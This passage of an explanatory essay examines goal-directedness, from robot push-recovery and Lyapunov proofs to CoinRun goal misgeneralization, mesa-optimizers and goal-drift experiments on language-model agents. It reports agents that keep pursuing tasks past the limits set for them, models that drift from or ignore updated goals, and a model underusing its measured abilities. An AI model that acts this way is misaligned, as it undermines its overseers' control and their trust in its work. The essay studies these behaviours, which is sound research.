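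The studies also differ in what the robot should return to. Liu uses a stable stance, and *LocoWM* uses keeping hold of a payload while walking. *P-BFM* (2026) requires the robot to get back to the right heading and horizontal speed within 3 or 5 seconds, and cautions against reading the result as a general rate of recovery from falls. Poddar and colleagues required the robot's center of mass to stay above 0.85 meters for a second, but allowed its torso to lean up to 72 degrees from vertical.

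Li and colleagues set a much stricter target for one of their two humanoids. It had to follow a recorded movement to the end and finish close to it, because a robot can stay upright while remaining permanently behind the movement it is copying. A robot that stumbles and then carries on half a second late has recovered by Liu's standard, but may have failed by this one. Even without a push, their original controller completed only 10 of 115 recorded movements.

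On real hardware, the policy from Poddar and colleagues got the robot upright in all 10 trials. In three of them, the robot's joints then began to oscillate rapidly and the team stepped in for safety, which a recording that ended once the robot was upright would not have shown.

### How much of a basin can anyone prove?

A push test covers only the pushes someone tries. For some controllers, engineers can prove that every state in a region leads to the target, usually with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches the target. In the example rule with $a = 0.5$, the squared gap $(x - 20)^2$ is a Lyapunov function, because each step divides it by four.

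The proof has two steps. The first is to check that the function falls at every state in some region except the target. The second is to find a level such that every state below it lies in that region. A system that starts below that level stays below it, because the function never rises there, so the system ends up at the target.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) notes that neural controllers typically lack such guarantees. Its method trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together, searches for states where the function does not decrease, and retrains on them. Verification software then checks the result. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a similar check succeeded for a simulated controller that uses a magnet to hold an iron ball in the air. The ball's basin of attraction was larger than the region the proof covered.

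The size of a proven region therefore depends partly on the proof. In an experiment in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026), retraining only the certificate enlarged the certified region by about a third, even though the controller was no more robust than before. Such a proof also applies only to the equations that model a robot, which leave out a real robot's worn gears and loose cables.

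### Nearby runs that drift apart

Some trained policies earn nearly all the available reward although their movements never settle into a repeatable pattern. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early study of this, displaced the states of simulated machines by 0.0001 and measured whether the disturbed and undisturbed runs came together again. They used the maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, which describes how the distance between two nearby runs changes:

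$$d_t \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda t}.$$

If $\lambda$ is negative, the runs converge. If it is positive, they separate.

On simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three training methods produced policies with negative exponents. On walking and running tasks, all three methods produced positive ones. The runs separated but stayed within a bounded region, called a chaotic attractor. A policy trained with the third method, Dreamer V3, earned almost full reward for balancing a pole while the system's state moved around such a region without settling. This policy returns to its target only if the target is the region rather than a single state.

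In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) also measured a simulated humanoid trained to walk. They then trained the policies further, replacing the original reward with one for staying close, in every observed dimension, to the best recorded run. SAC and PPO are two reinforcement learning methods.

| Policy | Average reward (maximum 1,000) | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 919.6 | 0.1918 |
| SAC after further training | 939.7 | 0.0034 |
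| PPO | 27.6 | 0.0117 |
| PPO after further training | 3.7 | 0.0048 |

If we read the exponents as rates per control step, the distance between two runs of the original SAC policy doubles about every 3.6 steps. A difference of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in fewer than 50 steps, yet the policy earns more than 90 percent of the maximum reward.

This is because the reward depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso. The positions of the arms and which foot is forward at a given moment don't affect it, so the policy isn't rewarded for restoring them. The SAC policy usually returns to the target set "torso upright, at the right height, moving at the right speed", but it doesn't return to one particular sequence of body positions. In some runs, though, the separation eventually made the robot fall.

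After further training, the distance takes about 200 steps to double. This is far more stable, but the exponent is still positive, so a displaced run doesn't come back in Ashby's strict sense. A low exponent isn't enough either. The PPO policies barely walk, yet their runs separate much more slowly than those of the original SAC policy, perhaps because two robots on the ground can differ in only a few ways.

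### Moving the coin

A policy can also recover well from disturbances while heading for a target its designers didn't intend. In 2022, Langosco and co-authors trained a policy to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the character usually ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before.

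In training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were the same target, like the robot's charging dock and the blue wall, and maximum entropy goal-directedness would have given both the same score. Moving the coin separated the two targets, and the policy still converges, but on the end of the level rather than the coin.

### Defining an optimizer by what happens inside it

The CoinRun result looks like a case of a system with its own goal, different from the one its designers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) is about this danger but defines the system differently. Under its definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The system doesn't have to affect the world.

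The training program is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible networks. If the network it finds also searches, the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making that objective match the one used in training.

By this definition, a thermostat and a bottle cap aren't optimizers, but a chess program that compares thousands of possible moves is one, even if nobody ever plays the move it picks. By Flint's definition, the thermostat would count as an optimizer and the unused chess program would not, because the heated room returns to 20 degrees, while the program doesn't move any board toward a target.

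Critics objected that the definition might exclude people, since probably no part of the brain stores an explicit objective and searches for ways to satisfy it. They also pointed to a small feed-forward network trained in a simple game in which keys open chests. The network learned to head for the nearest key, which could lead it astray in the same way as the CoinRun policy, but nothing about it required search. Mikulik, who co-wrote the definition, later recommended another of his posts as a companion to the original work, partly because it "deemphasises the mechanism of optimisation" (*All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*).

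### Search and control

Abram Demski distinguished two kinds of process in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try an option, see how well it scores, and easily discard it, as when an engineer's computer compares a thousand designs for a bridge. A control process has to act in the world and can't undo its actions, like a guided missile on its only flight. Demski thought both should count as "optimization" and that Hubinger and his co-authors had restricted the word to selection. He also noted that a controller needn't represent its objective anywhere, so an observer may have to infer it.

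He later applied the distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher is a learned system that works by internal search. A mesa-controller is any learned system that steers effectively toward something, whether by search, a thermostat-like rule or memorized responses.

The humanoid trained by Poddar and colleagues shows how the definitions differ. Its policy is a network with three hidden layers that takes joint readings and the direction of gravity as input and sets new joint positions 50 times a second. The policy, the robot's body and the floor together meet Flint's definition, because the robot ends up standing from many positions and after many pushes. The policy also seems to be a mesa-controller, but it probably isn't a mesa-optimizer, because there is no evidence that it generates and compares plans, and three hidden layers leave little room to do so.

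### Inner alignment without an inner objective

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, restated inner alignment in Flint's terms in the discussion under *The ground of optimization*. In his version, a capable AI system is aligned with its user if the two together form an optimizing system for what the user wants. Flint suggested starting instead with a person who is already pursuing a target. Adding an aligned system should then leave the target unchanged and help the person reach it faster or more reliably.

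Suppose someone wants the coin and lets the CoinRun policy play for her. Together they reliably end up with the coin on the training levels, but at the far wall on a level with the coin in the middle. Under Shah's version, this is misalignment regardless of whether the network represents a coin, a wall or anything else. He saw it as an advantage that this approach made "search" and "mesa-objective" less natural ideas.

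Flint also admitted that his terms leave out what an AI system is *trying* to do, which some researchers care about. Shah remarked that he might be able to lock puppies in cages but wouldn't do it, so nobody could learn from his behavior that he had the ability. Similarly, a system that helps its user in every test might be following the user's wishes, or some other goal that has matched them so far. Flint accepted that it was very hard to say much about intentions purely from the outside.

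### What each definition predicts

Suppose someone puts a low barrier between the robot and its dock, in a room that is new to it. If the robot handled many rooms and barriers in earlier tests, Flint's definition supports a prediction that it will reach the dock, because this disturbance belongs to the same class. If no test included a barrier, the definition gives no reason to expect success or failure, because nobody has checked whether this room is in the basin it describes.

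Knowing that the robot searches for plans would let us predict more of its behavior. A robot with a map, a way of predicting its own movements and an explicit objective could work out a route around a barrier even if it had never met one. It should also fail in particular ways. If its map doesn't show a locked door, it will plan to go through the door. If its objective is really to reach a blue wall, it should use all its skill to get there.

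That last prediction is not very distinctive. The CoinRun policy was also skillful at reaching the wrong place, and demonstrating this did not require showing that it searched. The danger that Hubinger and his co-authors described can therefore arise in a controller without a mesa-objective. Search would make the danger worse, because a policy that has only learned to jump over familiar obstacles should eventually be stopped by an unfamiliar one, while a policy that searches could look for a way past it.

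### Is convergence evidence of search?

Convergence over a wide range of disturbances is evidence of search only if a policy that didn't search would have been less likely to converge. For example, a robot that keeps its right hand on the wall will eventually get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. There are infinitely many such mazes, and the robot never compares routes in any of them.

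Hubinger and his co-authors gave a reason to expect a trained policy to use search. A policy that stored a separate response for every situation would have to be enormous, and training methods tend to favor simpler solutions. Searching for a good response when one is needed can be more compact. This is a good argument against a giant table of responses, but the right-hand rule is more compact than either a table or a search. The argument is strongest for tasks that have no such shortcut. We usually can't tell from the outside which tasks those are, because training may find a short rule that nobody has thought of.

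The variety of a robot's methods can also wrongly suggest that it considers its options. The humanoid absorbed small pushes with its ankles and moderate ones with its hips, took a step after larger ones, and put out its hands after the largest. E. S. Russell described the same variety in animals. A fixed network can produce this variety without considering options, because each push leaves the robot's body in a different state and the network can map different states to different movements. The detours of the *Portia* spiders also looked planned but were not.

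Some observations would be stronger evidence of search than reaching the target is. Given a map of the maze before it starts, a robot that searches should take the short way out, while a wall-follower will still go up every dead end on its right. A robot that searches should also tend to find better routes when it has longer to compute, whereas a feed-forward network runs the same number of steps however long we wait. Reversing the robot's wheels is a weaker test. A robot that searches could adapt if it learned of the change, but so could one built like Ashby's homeostat.

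## Do language-model agents return to their goals when disturbed?

Training determined what the CoinRun character ran toward, but a language model usually gets its target later, when someone types an instruction such as "maximize profits". The model is a network that continues text. As an agent, it also writes commands to tools. The results are added to its context, the text it reads before it writes more, and this creates a feedback loop.

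The system is the model together with its instructions, its tools and the task environment. Its state is the whole context plus the condition of the environment, because the model's weights normally stay fixed during a task. The target set contains the states that would satisfy the instruction. Typical disturbances are failed tools, distracting text, instructions that compete with the original one, and the length of the task. The time allowed is usually measured in steps.

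Instructions and disturbances both reach the model as text. If a user writes "minimize emissions instead" halfway through a task, that could be a new target or an attempt to divert the agent from the old one, depending on whether the user is entitled to change the goal. Language-model agents are very easy to retarget, and Krakovna and Kumar suspected that systems that are easy to retarget would also be easy to disturb.

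### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage the portfolio of an imaginary investment firm. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, to tell the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals. The agent traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving news articles and emails that favored the other goal but contained no direct instruction to switch.

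The researchers measured *goal drift*, or how far an agent deviates from its original objective, by comparing its behavior under pressure with an undisturbed run. If an agent put 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60 percent under pressure, its drift was 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt also described this as the agent's "one and only goal" and instructed the agent to spend its whole budget on it.

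The stronger prompt may have made the agents more robust, or it may have narrowed the target. A manager told only to maximize profits might reasonably worry that angry investors will hurt profits.

In a harder test, the agent had a temporary goal of making profits for up to 64 steps, supposedly as a means to cutting emissions. It then had to notice that this phase was over and sell the stocks it had bought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, though it sometimes left a few old stocks unsold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Overall, the agents were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

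Length alone doesn't seem to explain the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token (a word or piece of a word), most drift scores were much lower. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. The agents seem to have been continuing a pattern in their own past behavior, although most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant.

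### Staying put and coming back

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, using the profit goal and a strongly worded prompt. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B showed no drift over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

This shows that the emails and articles failed to move the models away from their goal, but not that the models would return to it if something else did move them. To test this, Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue for 10 more steps. Because the context is part of the state, a record written by another model is a different starting state, so the experiment tests how far the basin of attraction extends. Menon and colleagues also scored the current portfolio instead of cumulative purchases,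 so an agent that corrected itself could return to a score of zero.

The table gives the results of this test and three others. "Thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they act.

| Model | Takes over after GPT-4o mini has drifted | Takes over after a 32-step temporary goal | System prompt reversed after 15 steps | User contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovers | Recovers | Switches | Keeps the system goal in every run |
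| GPT-5 mini | Recovers | Doesn't recover reliably | Switches | Keeps the system goal in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Recovers only in part | Doesn't recover reliably | Switches | Mostly follows the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifts further | Doesn't recover reliably | Switches | Mostly follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Recovers only in part | Doesn't recover reliably | Usually switches | Keeps the system goal more often than the standard version |
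| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifts to some extent | Doesn't recover reliably | Keeps the old goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | Doesn't recover reliably | Keeps the old goal | Third best, after the two GPT models |

After the 32-step temporary goal, most of the models identified their current goal correctly and spent new money on profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they already held. They would appear to have returned to the target if an observer recorded only their purchases, but not if the observer recorded the whole portfolio. Rajcic and Søgaard stress this kind of dependence on the observer. The wording of the target also matters. In the first takeover test, GPT-5 mini recovered consistently only when the prompt explicitly required the whole budget, including stocks already held, to serve the goal.

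Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 kept to their old goal after the system prompt changed. The new prompt had changed their target, so keeping to the old goal was a failure to update rather than persistence, as it would be for a thermostat that ignored a change to its dial.

Menon and colleagues ran a similar simulation of a hospital emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Staff messages and patient deaths pushed the agent to rank patients by medical need instead. Each critical patient had a 20 percent chance of dying at every step. After taking over from a drifting GPT-4o mini, all the newer models except Qwen3 went back to putting insured patients first. Menon and colleagues think the task may have been easier because it only required sorting a queue. The agents' own leanings may also matter, and many people would prefer an agent that abandoned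 this goal.

Training can therefore give a model tendencies that compete with its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) had agents write software while obeying a constraint in the system prompt. It found that drift was stronger in one direction than the other, and that it likely depends on adversarial pressure, accumulated context, and how well the constraint fits the model's values.

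### Falling short of one's abilities

An agent that misses its target may lack the ability to reach it, or it may have the ability and not use it. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieves with what its own measured abilities would allow:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A - C}{B - C}.$$

Here $A$ is the model's average result on the task, $B$ is the best average result that any policy with the same abilities could achieve, and $C$ is the average result of acting at random. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

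In one task, Everitt and colleagues gave a model three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and asked it to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 percent. They first tested how accurately the model estimated heights when that was its only job, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. The model's score is its actual improvement over choosing blocks at random, divided by the improvement in the simulation. With three blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm. If the simulated towers average 16.2 cm and the model's actual towers average 15.9 cm, its score is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75.

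Most of the eight models scored below 1 on some tasks, meaning they did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so.

This score doesn't penalize a system for being weak, but it fails for the patient in the 1943 paper who always spills the water. If drinking counts as 1 and spilling as 0, the best result his abilities allow is no better than chance, so his score is zero divided by zero. Partial credit for how close the glass gets to his mouth would fix this.

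A model can also score 1 without being disturbed. Two of the tests did include disturbances. In one, the model had to plan and build two towers of similar height while 20 percent of its actions were replaced with random ones and 20 percent of the updates contained a distracting Wikipedia passage. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out their plans as well as they did when building was the whole task. GPT-4o had built almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others in this test. In the second test, a 15-block tower collapsed at a set height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks were also more likely to rebuild.

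### Obstacles, detours and false starts

Plasticity is easier to test in a maze. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B text maps of up to 15 by 15 squares and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Rotating the map, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference to its performance.

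They then added a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17 percent of runs and still reached the goal in 98.9 percent. In a harder maze with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3 percent of runs. An agent with no preference between the routes would do so about half the time. The key had a smaller effect on whether the agent arrived, which it did in 71.4 percent of runs with the key and 75.5 percent without it.

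*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) tests persistence more directly. While a model was writing a program in several steps, the experimenters inserted a false start to the next step and checked whether the model could adapt and still complete it. The model succeeded about 63 percent of the time when the false start was easy to ignore or work around, but only about 15 percent when it was hard. Even when the model failed, some of its components often still encoded the correct next step, and doubling their output sometimes helped the model recover. So a system can retain a standard for what it should do next even when its behavior doesn't return to that standard.

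According to *When Tools Fail* (2026), an agent recovering from a failed tool should retry if the fault is temporary, switch to another method if it is permanent, and stop gracefully if no alternative exists. Stopping is not a return to the target, but it fits Barandiaran and Rama's view that a goal-directed agent should sometimes give up. Developers reported in 2026 that long-running agents sometimes keep pursuing a task past limits set for them. This is persistence if the target is the task alone, but failure if the target includes the limits.

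False information is a disturbance that is harder to detect than a broken tool. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), corrupting the information agents received reduced their performance on two sets of tasks, and where the corruption entered mattered more than its type. The agents often passed on altered information without detecting the change. They resembled the thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor, which keeps its reading at the target while the room gets cold.

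### Two copies of Claude

Conversations between models sometimes converge even when nobody has given them a target. In May 2025, Anthropic described such a case in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. Two copies left to talk freely tended to move from philosophy to profuse gratitude, and then to spiritual language, emoji and near silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to the card, as quoted in *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, models also entered the state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of tests that gave them a specific task or role.

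*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the state within the first half and stayed there, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. The replication shows that the state isn't limited to one company's models, but it is weaker evidence of a wide basin because every conversation had the same open-ended prompt and began with "Hello!"

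*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) varied the openings more. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. Each model's conversations ended in a characteristic region of these numbers. The results were similar when they repeated some of the runs or removed the debating roles. Because they had subtracted the topic average, the conversations converged more on a manner of talking than on a subject.

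They also calculated a separation score for each model and treated any value above 1 as evidence of a distinct region. But for a model $A$ and its nearest neighbor $B$, the score works out to

$$1 + \frac{W_B}{W_A} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A},$$

where $W$ is the spread of a model's endpoints and $\mu$ is their center. It can never fall below 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. The reported scores, from 1.50 to 4.08, therefore don't establish separation. The plots and repeated runs are better evidence.

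When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each usually ended up between its own region and its partner's. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way toward its partners' regions, and Claude Haiku about a quarter. A partner acts like the constant push in the example rule, which made the value settle at 22 instead of 20.

Two copies of Claude talking to each other plausibly meet Flint's definition, since their conversations move from varied openings to a small set of endings. It is unclear whether anything aims at those endings. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the convergence to a small bias that grows as the copies respond to each other. If every message were 5 percent more effusive than the one before, the 60th would be almost 18 times as effusive as the first.

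The negative-feedback condition proposed to exclude the marble would probably exclude this case too, because on that explanation each copy amplifies the last message and nothing measures the distance to bliss. Wright's historical condition also seems to exclude it, since Anthropic says the state emerged without intentional training. Heylighen's energy condition is no clearer here than for Lenia.

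Bedau's condition is harder to apply, because the behavior may have a benefit. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that some models gave more safe answers to harmful requests after these conversations, although a conversation about arithmetic had the same effect on one model. Even if the benefit is real, it may be accidental, as when rain waters a farm.

When the models could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual phase, according to the system card passage reprinted in Nautilus. This is the most telling evidence that they weren't pursuing that phase as a goal, because a system with that goal wouldn't stop before reaching it just because it could. The endings also vary between versions of Claude. In *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, the most common topic was consciousness for Opus 4 but performativity for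 Opus 4.6.

### How much of the target depends on the context?

Menon and colleagues' results suggest that a clearly worded goal can give an agent a stable target, but that the target's basin is narrow for many models. Given the same instruction, Qwen3 stayed on target when its own record was clean but drifted further when it inherited a bad one. Milnor's rule with two basins is similar, since starting points on either side of one half end in different places. GPT-5.1 recovered from every bad record in the stock-trading tests, so its basin was wider.

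An agent that adopts a new goal at a user's request is a better example of context resetting the target. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly adopted the new goal, whereas Qwen3 usually resisted a user's contrary instruction, even though it readily continued another model's mistakes. Commands and examples therefore seem to affect an agent differently, and resistance to one doesn't predict resistance to the other. In either case, the target belongs to the model and its context together, just as the heated room's target belongs to the whole system and not to the switch alone.

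These rates may not hold for later models. The newest models in Menon and colleagues' experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and companies have since released stronger ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Arike and colleagues had already advised against using their tests to compare future models, because the best model of the time barely drifted. But their models could drift when continuing another model's record, and this weakness carried over to the next generation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, never bought the wrong stocks when it continued its own records, but it sometimes did when it continued GPT-4o mini's. A newer model that ignores hostile emails may have the same weakness, and testing for this would require starting the model from a record that already contains drift.
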